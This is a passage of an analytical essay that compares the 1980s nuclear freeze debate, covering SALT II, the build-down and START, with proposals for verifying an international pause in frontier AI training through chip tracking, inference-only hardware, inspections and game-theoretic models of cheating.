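Many of those critics preferred SALT II. Miller thought relying on it was perhaps the only way to get some form of freeze in the short term, because both governments were already observing its limits.

SALT II also required some reductions, which Forsberg's freeze did not. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 later. The Soviet Union had declared about 2,500 at the signing, so it would have had to give up about 250. The United States had declared just under 2,300 and could have met the limit by scrapping a few dozen old bombers already in storage. But the treaty would have let both sides put more warheads on their remaining missiles, so the Soviet Union would probably have had more warheads than under a freeze, despite having fewer launchers.

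The fear that the freeze campaign would crowd out SALT II rests on the premises that the treaty was within reach and that the campaign made ratification less likely. The first premise was weak by 1982. Ratification needed a president who would ask the Senate for it, and Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his election campaign. In December 1979, as Asman noted, the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted a report calling the treaty contrary to the national security interest, by 10 votes to 0 with seven members voting "present." Reagan did pledge on May 31, 1982, when the freeze campaign was near its height, not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union also showed restraint.

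The second premise is more plausible, because something similar had happened under Carter. According to Jacobson, Carter wanted a complete test ban, so he did not press the Senate to approve the two treaties setting the 150-kiloton limit, which Nixon and Ford had signed. He left office without the ban, and the Senate did not approve the treaties until 1990. But Carter controlled the American negotiating agenda, whereas the freeze campaign could only change what voters and senators were willing to accept.

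Critics worried that hopes of an early freeze would undercut public support for more limited agreements. Charles Mathias, a Republican senator who favored arms control, said that he did not oppose the freeze but that it might "impede getting that job done," meaning actual reductions. Liberal senators had already attacked SALT II because its ceilings were too high, so a movement that called for much more could have made a modest treaty harder to defend.

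Neidle thought the campaign could instead help a limited agreement. He told the Federation of American Scientists that it could create the consensus a president needed to get a test ban through the Senate. He also thought the campaign needed the test ban, because every important cause needs some successes and a test ban could come relatively quickly.

Hyland called it a "terrible dilemma" that the movement needed a simple and comprehensive proposal to win public support, when every witness that day had shown that the details were complicated. Stone answered that negotiators could come home with an agreement full of loopholes and still keep the public's support, as long as people believed the negotiators had honestly tried to stop everything. His solution required an administration that wanted a freeze, and nobody expected Reagan's to want one.

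### The rival sequences

By 1983 Congress was considering three ways of combining a halt with reductions:

| | Kennedy-Hatfield | Jackson-Warner | Build-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Freeze testing, production and deployment | Reduce to equal and much lower levels | Retire two warheads for each new one |
| Next step | Reduce, by annual percentages or similar means | Freeze at the lower levels | Repeat as long as either side modernizes |
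| New weapons | Stop when the freeze takes effect | Continue during the reductions | Continue, at a price |
| View of the balance | Rough parity | Dangerous Soviet lead | None stated |

The Federation of American Scientists complained that the Jackson-Warner resolution did not say what its freeze would cover. But the resolution's plan to reduce forces before freezing them had an advantage, if negotiators could achieve it, because the freeze would not preserve large and vulnerable missile forces.

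Deep reductions could also make a first strike easier, as Kissinger argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), using Reagan's START proposal as an example. The danger depends on how many warheads an attacker has for each target. In 1983 the Soviet Union had about five land-based warheads for every American silo. START would have cut those warheads by about half, to 2,500, but it would also have limited each side to 850 missiles of all kinds. If the United States had kept 400 of its missiles in silos, the Soviet Union would have had more than six warheads for each silo. The administration later loosened the missile limit, following the Scowcroft Commission's advice to count warheads instead.

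Senator William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, proposed the build-down in January 1983. Ronald Lehman, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Forces*, a secret paper for the White House, objected that the plan was ambiguous and would hurt the United States under any interpretation. An attachment to his memo gave a useful example. The United States expected to have six Trident submarines by 1985. Each would carry 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece:

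6 × 24 × 8 = 1,152 new warheads

At a ratio of two old warheads retired for each new one, the United States would have had to retire 2,304, for a net reduction of 1,152, or about 12 percent of its strategic warheads in 1982.

The real reduction could have been much smaller. Poseidon missiles carried about ten warheads each but counted as 14 under the SALT II rules, so the Navy could have provided the 2,304 warheads on paper by retiring only 165 Poseidons. Those missiles held about 1,650 warheads, which would have made the true reduction about 500 instead of 1,152. The Federation warned Kennedy and Hatfield about such "false reductions" in a letter that spring. The Navy was already replacing Poseidons with Tridents, so the rule might have required little beyond what the Navy was going to do anyway.

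Lehman had the opposite worry. If the rule applied to missiles and bombers instead of warheads, the United States would have had to retire 1,660 old ones to deploy the 830 new ones it planned. It would have been left with 1,443, while the Soviet Union could have kept about 2,400 because its force was already modern. This assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy almost nothing new. But it introduced several new types of missile later in the decade, and it would have had to retire two older missiles or bombers for each new missile it deployed.

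Lehman's complaint resembled the administration's case against the freeze. Any rule that penalizes new weapons is harder on the side about to modernize, and in 1983 American officials believed that side was the United States.

Paine objected that the build-down limited only the number of weapons, when three-quarters or more of the arms race was about what they could do. The attachment to Lehman's memo supports him. The administration planned to replace about 2,100 Minuteman warheads with 1,000 on the MX, which would have satisfied the build-down rule without any further cuts. Alton Frye was more sympathetic. He saw the build-down as a short-term measure in case a comprehensive agreement took too long, and expected shrinking forces to push military planners toward weapons that could survive an attack.

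On October 4, 1983, Reagan added a more elaborate build-down to the American position at START. A country would give up two old warheads for each new one on a multiple-warhead land-based missile, but only three for every two new ones on submarine missiles, and one for each new one on small single-warhead missiles. This partly answered the complaint that the original plan treated all warheads as equally dangerous. Under the new ratio, the United States would have had to give up 1,728 old warheads for the six Tridents. At the end of that month, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set Kennedy's freeze aside. It then voted 84 to 13 to keep a build-down amendment under consideration, on the understanding that its sponsors would withdraw it. The Soviet Union rejected the new proposal.

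### What happened to the talks

The timing of the talks offers little evidence that the freeze campaign distracted the administration from negotiating reductions. Reagan had been in office for more than a year without opening strategic talks when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution in March 1982. Miller wrote that month that public pressure might push the administration to negotiate much sooner than it wanted, and the START talks opened on June 29. Officials had said in March that their preparations were almost complete, so the campaign may have moved the date forward by only a few months.

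The main interruption came in December 1983, when the Soviet delegation also left START because of NATO's new missiles in Europe. Strategic talks resumed 15 months later.

Asman offered a better argument that domestic pressure was harming the negotiations. Congress had tied its support for the MX to greater American flexibility at START, and he said this gave Moscow a veto over the missile and a reason to wait for further concessions. Congress had indeed become less reliable. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with a December 1982 vote that held up money for producing the MX. They wrote that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons program before. But the Soviet government had other reasons to hold out in 1983, above all the missiles about to arrive in Europe, so the failure of the talks that year does not show that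 Asman was right.

The Soviet Union submitted its own proposal for a comprehensive freeze to the United Nations on the same day that Reagan announced his build-down. Five weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Authorities in the New York area refused to let Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's plane land, so someone else read his speech. In it, he invited all the nuclear powers to stop building up their arsenals and said that the two superpowers could begin by themselves. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December, 84 to 19, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the administration dismissed it as propaganda.

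Supporters could now say that Moscow had formally endorsed a comprehensive freeze, and several Soviet specialists said informally that their government would consider narrower versions if the full one proved infeasible. Critics could answer that Moscow liked the idea because it would stop the new American missiles. The United States could have tested the offer by asking for inspectors at Soviet warhead plants, but it never did.

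In December 1983, the freeze campaign changed its strategy at its fourth national conference. It would now ask Congress to stop funding nuclear warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles and antisatellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped these activities. Negotiations on a comprehensive freeze would follow. The 1984 Democratic platform promised similar moratoria, and the party's nominee, Walter Mondale, supported them.

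The shift to a cutoff of funds addressed much of the criticism that the freeze took time and attention from negotiated reductions. A cutoff could start without a treaty, and it covered tests, which each side could already observe. But it shrank the coalition in Congress, because members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile. The National Academies reported that by the spring of 1984 the freeze had become just one of several arms-control initiatives in Congress. Reagan won 49 states that November.

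Legislated limits on weapons testing outlasted the freeze campaign. In 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from testing its antisatellite weapon against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held no such tests. In 1992 Hatfield and two other senators won a nine-month halt to American nuclear testing, which later presidents extended.

### Whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

Some historians go further and argue that the movement helped bring about reductions. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner disputed the view that Reagan's military buildup had produced the treaties. George H. W. Bush had said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and credited peace through strength. Wittner replied that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American power had intimidated them. Their testimony matters, but they had as much reason as Bush to favor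 their own account.

In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, Wittner traced the first signs of influence to early 1981, when Western European leaders pressed Washington to resume talks on intermediate-range missiles. European protest and European governments are a more likely cause than the American campaign, which had only just held its first national conference then.

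Knopf (1998) argued in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* that scholars often treat domestic politics as an obstacle to agreements, or assume that the public only reacts to its leaders. He thought that protest could also make a government want to cooperate. In *Beyond two-level games*, a study of the intermediate-range talks, he argued that a popular model of negotiation did not distinguish enough between the ways domestic and international politics interact. The distinction is useful here because European protest reached Reagan largely through allied governments, while the freeze campaign reached him mainly through Congress.

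The best evidence that the freeze had influence through Congress comes from Asman, an opponent of the freeze, who wrote that the administration was "bowing to this pressure" from members of Congress, arms-control specialists and the press when it revised its START proposal in 1983. Moderate members were offering votes for the MX in exchange for a more negotiable American position, and the build-down became part of the bargain. These members did not support the freeze, but it had made arms control too popular for them to support the MX without getting something in return.

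Henry Maar, a historian of the campaign, used internal White House documents to show how seriously Reagan's staff took it. He concluded that the movement helped create the conditions in which the Cold War ended. The documents are good evidence that the staff were concerned, but the White House could change its public relations more easily than its negotiating position. Reagan could also address the public's fear without a freeze, as he did in March 1983 by promising protection through missile defenses. That plan later became an obstacle to reductions.

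Pressure from the movement is one of several possible explanations for why Reagan negotiated. Donaghy's *The Second Cold War* describes a briefing on American plans for nuclear war that Reagan received in the autumn of 1983. Reagan recalled its subject as events that "could lead to the end of civilization." His horror of nuclear war may have done as much as the protests to make him want an agreement. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the strategic reductions to support American military primacy. Public pressure could explain why Reagan negotiated without explaining what he asked for. The START treaty cut Soviet heavy missiles in half and let the United States keep the Trident II, which freeze supporters would not have chosen.

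Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again* (2026), by participants in the 1980s movement, goes much further, saying that activists forced the Reagan administration to negotiate and started a process that cut nuclear weapons by more than 80 percent. The movement probably sped up the opening of START and made the American position more flexible in 1983. But most of the reductions came after the Soviet Union broke up, and both countries kept modernizing their remaining weapons, which the freeze was supposed to prevent.

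## Verifying a pause in AI development

An AI development pause would temporarily stop companies and governments from training AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computation. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Most proposals would halt large-scale training but allow inference, so people could keep using existing models.

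Supporters of a pause have to answer much the same questions as supporters of the freeze: what must stop, how outsiders would know it had stopped, and how much hidden activity they could tolerate. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos," that the inputs are general-purpose, and that whoever continued while others paused might inherit the lead. They called detectability a lower standard than verifiability but thought even detection would be much harder for AI than for other technologies.

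Favaro and Clark still wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and they expected Anthropic to join one if other leading developers verifiably paused too. They warned that verification systems like the INF Treaty's had taken decades to build. The INF talks took only six years, but the negotiators started with satellites, treaty language and habits of consultation dating back to SALT, much more than negotiators of an AI pause would have.

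### What would have to stop

The word "pause" covers several proposals, as "freeze" did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the closest to Forsberg's comprehensive freeze. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to enforce the limit. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

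An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security journal, examines a much weaker agreement, under which both countries could keep training models but would have to declare large runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Other researchers propose stopping the production of any chips that can train models.

Negotiators would also have to choose between limiting what AI systems can do and limiting the compute that goes into them. *AI breakout time*, an essay modeled on the nuclear agreement that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb, starts with a limit on capability. It notes that a pause under such a limit could hold each company at its own level or let those behind catch up with the leader.

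Supporters of a pause care about capability, but it is hard to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how INF inspectors distinguished banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts on either side could check such a reading. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm. They were writing about military AI, but a pause based on capability would have the same problem, because a model that fails a test may pass it when given better instructions.

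Compute is easier to measure. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure chips' speed, memory and connections, and that only a few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models. But a compute limit would weaken whenever someone found a more efficient training method, much as the SALT limits on launchers weakened when both sides put more warheads on each one.

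The main AI activities can be matched with items in the freeze, roughly from easiest to hardest to monitor:

| AI activity | Closest item in the freeze | What outsiders could check | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Making plutonium | A few factories and their suppliers | Chips that already exist |
| Building large data centers | Digging missile silos | Satellite images, power supply | What the chips are doing |
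| Large training runs | Assembling missiles at known plants | Chip records, network traffic | Hidden sites, runs split among several sites |
| Inference | Dual-capable aircraft | Chip design, samples of the work | Chips switched to training |
| Research on algorithms | Designing and assembling warheads | Staff, code, internal records | Small teams using few chips |

Research on algorithms is the hardest to verify because a small team can find a better way to train models using a modest number of chips, and its members can carry the idea away in their heads. A ban on large training runs would not stop this work. Developers could try new methods on small, permitted models and save them for when the pause ended. Carl Duckett had feared that missile guidance tested on space rockets could allow breakout in the same way.

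### Chips, data centers and power

Proposals for verifying a pause focus on chips, data centers and electricity because training a leading model requires industrial-scale facilities. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI had probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of 2026. The chips were in a Texas data center larger than Central Park. A satellite can find a building that size, with its cooling equipment and power lines, about as easily as it can find a missile silo.

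Favaro and Clark's comparison is therefore right about the training run but not about the data center where it happens. A silo has one purpose, so an analyst can learn something useful by counting silos. The chips in a data center could be used to train a new model, serve customers or do work for an intelligence agency. A better comparison is the missile plant at Votkinsk, where inspectors had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. But they could measure what left the plant, whereas a training run produces a file that fits on a few disk drives and can be sent out by cable.

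Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Engineers have proposed security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Many of these tools still have to be built or tested against a determined cheater. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype good enough to show that chips said to be running inference were not substantially helping to train a model.

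### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

A rough calculation shows what a cheater would need. Suppose a government secretly plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That speed is an assumption, equal to about 40 percent of the peak for Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. The run would take:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

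This is about 40,000 years of work for one chip, about four years for 10,000 chips, or about five months for 100,000. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same capability, so they shorten the run in proportion:

| Hidden chips | Original method | Method 3 times as efficient | Method 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4 years |
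| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |

If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, which few buildings draw. Ten thousand chips would need about 14 megawatts, which a factory could plausibly use. The smaller cluster would be easier to hide but would have to stay hidden for longer. At the 30 percent yearly chance of discovery used earlier for a secret warhead program, a four-year run on the smaller cluster would have about a 76 percent chance of being caught, and a five-month run on the larger one about 14 percent. The larger cluster's yearly chance would actually be higher, however, because there would be more to notice.

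A tenfold gain in efficiency would let the cheater use a cluster of only 10,000 chips and still finish the run in five months. If the number of operations needed halved every year, which is an assumption, not a forecast, that gain would take a little over three years. After ten years, about 100 chips could finish the original run in five months. Because researchers could not test their ideas at full scale, a pause would probably slow these gains, but it would not stop them.

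Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every enforcement policy may have a "breakdown point," a size below which a government can no longer police training runs. The table shows why that point matters more the longer a pause lasts. A fixed limit on the number of operations would permit better models each year, and lowering the limit to compensate would eventually bring it down to runs that nobody could find.

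Negotiators would also need to know how much compute existing models had used. There are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release the figures. At the chip speed assumed here, Fithian's numbers for Astra would give roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. But if the chips in Texas were three times as fast, the run used three times as many operations. Duckett had the same worry about an initial inventory for the nuclear freeze.

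### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause that could last about ten years. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in the Nautilus interview and defended it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in the newspaper Mint.

Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would restrict certain operations that training depends on, so even a large number of them would be of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models, in some cases by building one model's weights into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few people want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause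 would make them a better investment. Governments would meanwhile register the existing training chips, monitor their use and gradually retire them.

The plan deals with the dual-capable problem through equipment design, as SALT II tried to do for bombers. AI companies might accept different chips if those chips ran existing models cheaply.

The chip supply chain also gives the AI proposal an advantage the freeze lacked. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian said China had come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but still needed parts from abroad. In 1982 both superpowers could make every part of a nuclear weapon at home, so no outside supplier could have helped enforce the freeze.

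Existing chips are a weaker point, as existing plutonium was for the freeze. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census. Fithian expects good records because chips are expensive and American companies report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. A defense ministry hiding chips from a foreign government would have no such reason to report them. If a country had 5 million training chips and inspectors could account for 98 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the five-month run in the example.

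Fithian replied that it would be hard to divert a fleet of this size while pretending to use it for something else. He added that all of China had less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. This gap should reassure Americans about Chinese cheating more than it reassures the Chinese about American cheating, since 100,000 missing chips would be a much smaller share of the American total.

Inference-only chips might also help someone train a model in secret. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many tasks and adjusting the weights according to the results. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the computation, so a secret developer could run them on flexible inference chips and have fewer training chips to hide. A chip with an approved model built into its circuits could not be used this way, because it could never run the adjusted model. The strictest design is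 therefore also the easiest to verify, but its owners could not update the built-in weights to fix safety problems.

Holliday and his co-authors would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves," where researchers could use training chips for declared and open work. This raises the same difficulty Hyland found in Paine's exceptions to the freeze. A few preserves with inspectors inside would be manageable, but their scientists would be finding more efficient ways to train models. Holliday's team concedes that such gains would make cheating easier to hide, and that the feasible length of a pause depends partly on how fast efficiency improves. Fithian said that the tools for checking existing chips would probably take some time to become reliable. A pause would need those tools from its first day, before the new chips were available.

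### What inspectors would learn

The War on the Rocks article begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each government had based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept and how much spying it would risk, rather than on a figure from seismologists. The treaty they signed that summer avoided the dispute by not covering underground tests.

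The article applies this history to the agreement on declared training runs. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. To confirm that a run had stayed below the limit, it might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were working on. From this it could also learn how fast a country could mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work.

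The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem depends on the technology. Missile silos are easy to recognize and stand apart from ordinary industry, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is as conspicuous as a silo field, but like a fermenter it has both harmless and dangerous uses.

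As a remedy, the author proposes "filterability," meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected and kept. Specialists in warhead verification face a similar problem. The author admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work for AI chips against a determined government.

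In the freeze debate, better seismology had reduced the need for inspectors, but better analysis of AI monitoring data could make governments less willing to accept monitoring. An AI system that helps inspectors find a forbidden run could also reveal, from a series of innocent reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Governments would have to consider what future systems might extract from data collected today.

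A complete halt to large training runs would reduce this problem somewhat. Inspectors would only need to know that a cluster was not training a large model, and would have less reason to ask how long a run lasted or what it produced. Freeze supporters made a similar argument for a complete test ban. But a pause that permits inference would still be harder to verify than a factory closure, because the chips would keep running.

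Research on algorithms would require the most intrusive checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan for "Whole-Lab Inspection," under which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies. They could also read, but not change, staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Supporters think this would let inspectors enforce detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

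They may be right about the companies that inspectors enter. But inspectors who can read a company's code can learn its most valuable methods, and each government would be letting its rival's inspectors into some of its most important firms. A similar worry helped persuade the United States to drop its demand for wide-ranging inspections in the INF talks. Whole-lab inspection also could not find a secret laboratory. Governments would still depend on intelligence, chip records and people willing to talk to do that.

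Negotiators could ban large training runs and leave out research, the hardest part to verify, as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. This would make an agreement easier to reach. But while underground tests did not make explosions in the atmosphere harder to detect, unrestricted research on algorithms would steadily reduce the size of the training runs that inspectors had to find.

### How growing compute shortens the warning

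A pause could weaken over time even if nobody discovered a better algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI systems. The one that is six months behind secretly starts again, and the other has to discover this and respond before the cheater catches up.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the cheater advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption supplies 81 percent of the cheater's progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the cheater's research capacity doubles every year. A cheater who waits therefore starts from the same capability but catches up faster.

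Whether a government cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives illustrative values to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A successful cheater gets 3.2, and one caught in time falls back to 1.0, because the other side resumes the race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is no better than complying when:

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) = 2.5

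The solution is about 32 percent. This is close to Harold Brown's view that a Soviet planner would find even a somewhat less than even chance of detection too risky. But the monitors have to achieve it before the cheater catches up, so they need to search harder as that time shrinks:

| Months into the pause | Time a cheater needs to catch up | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
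| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Once the last figure falls below 1.0, which is the value of an open race, neither country will pay for the monitoring. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never start. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting research after a violation would have the same effect. Rivals that were closer in strength would have even less time.

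Gan warns that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The scenario is more useful for showing that a fixed standard of detection can become inadequate even while both sides comply. Monitors who needed ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

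The result depends on compute continuing to grow. The hardwired pause would remove much of that growth by ending the production of training chips, and how fast algorithms improve would then matter more. The result also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's example, the cheater overtakes the paused leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the most advanced level first. The cheater therefore gains only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

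Deterrence in this model also leaves a large risk. At a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan's formula implies that a cheater would still have about a 51 percent chance of success under the most monitoring both countries would pay for at the start of the pause. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

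### Why a small violation might matter more

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons usually point to other differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and reported common objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, with private groups doing much of the work. She argued that the comparison can still be useful because we learn something from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Most of these differences make cheating harder to find, but the freeze supporters' strongest argument depended on what a successful cheater would gain.

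Verification is adequate if any violation small enough to hide is also too small to matter. That standard was plausible for warheads, since 200 secret ones would have added less than 1 percent to an arsenal of 25,000. But even one secret AI model could matter, because its owner could copy it onto every chip able to run it and might use it to speed up the next round of research. The War on the Rocks article notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

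But it is unclear how much a hidden advance would matter. Leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and none has gained permanent control of the field. A secret model somewhat better than the public ones might give a government better cyberweapons or faster research for a few months, but its rival would still have nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage is most plausible if AI systems can improve their successors with little human help, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of fading. Favaro and Clark thought this could happen before most institutions were ready, but wrote that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

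Secret warheads would also have mattered more as the two arsenals shrank. Under an AI pause, the risk from cheating would grow as training became more efficient, even without any reductions.

A hardwired pause could make cheating less useful as well as less likely. If most of the world's chips ran only approved models, a government that secretly trained another model would have few chips to run it on. The government could still use the model for a few important tasks, such as designing a cyberattack, but it could not quickly run millions of copies.

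How good verification must be depends on how dangerous a short secret lead would be. If only a much more powerful model would give a dangerous lead, and training it took 100,000 chips for several months, chip records and visits to data centers might be adequate at first. If a modest improvement could be decisive, inspectors would have to find clusters of perhaps 10,000 chips, or a few researchers with a new idea, soon enough for the other side to respond. None of the monitoring tools described in 2026 had been shown to be capable of this.

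## Who would gain from an AI pause, and how it would end

The officials who told Congress in 1982 that a nuclear freeze would lock in a disadvantage believed the United States was behind. In 2026 the United States was ahead in AI, and American opponents of a pause feared losing that lead. Chinese officials also opposed slowing down because they thought it would make the American lead permanent.

### A lead of about seven months

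In mid-September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States "will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed AI rules into law. President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that only China was happy about it. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported these statements alongside Chinese reactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to give themselves room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing saw calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance."

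Xi Jinping had acknowledged the danger in June, when he warned of a "loss of control." But Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that regulators should not hold back AI because of one fear or another, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. That exception could be large, since those are the systems that most worry supporters of a pause.

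In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, based on an estimate published that year. The gap in hardware was probably larger. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export controls, so he had reason to describe the gap as wide.

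Whether a pause would help China depends on what it stops. If an agreement set one ceiling for everyone at the level of the best American models, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it. That would take about seven months at their recent pace, and would end the American lead in models. If each country stopped where it was, the lead would last as long as the pause did. A halt to making training chips would also preserve the American advantage in hardware. Johnson's fear therefore applies to the common ceiling, and Beijing's complaint applies to the other two designs. Each government can reject a pause because it expects the other's preferred version.

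Amodei's "breathing room" is also short. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, it would last 14. After that, they would need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which Amodei had just said democracies should keep as far behind as possible.

The expectation that the weaker side will refuse has some historical support, since Moscow rejected the freeze William Foster proposed in 1964. But Japan accepted the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke also surveyed and which fixed Japan's battleship tonnage at 60 percent of the American or British figure. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, so the bargain suited both sides for about 12 years.

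A simple inequality shows when a pause between unequal countries could benefit both. Let *W* be the difference to a government between winning and losing the AI race, and *L* the cost to it of a disaster that would hurt everyone. A pause lowers the chance of that disaster by *r* and shifts the odds of winning by *s* from one country to the other. Ignoring the cost of delaying AI's benefits, both countries gain if:

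*r* × *L* > *s* × *W*

Suppose both governments think a disaster would be four times as bad as losing the race, and a pause would make it 5 percentage points less likely. Both then gain as long as the pause shifts the odds of winning by less than 20 points. But an official who considers the warnings a conspiracy thinks a pause would not reduce the risk, and on that estimate any pause that shifts the odds of winning leaves one country worse off. Disagreement about the danger is therefore at least as large an obstacle as the gap between the two countries.

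Two scholars at the National University of Singapore described the obstacle differently. Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems, wrote that competition made coordinated compliance "strategically irrational for either party." Alex Capri, an expert on trade and technology, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up because it fears the other. If Capri is right, both countries would benefit from a pause that both kept, and the main difficulty is verifying it.

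Washington could also make a pause more attractive to Beijing by offering something in exchange, as it did with Japan in 1922. Chips are the obvious candidate. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial of November 12, accused the United States of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The inference-only chips of the hardwired pause might make a trade possible, because the United States could sell China computing power of little use for training. Neither government had publicly proposed this.

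### Whether narrower agreements should come first

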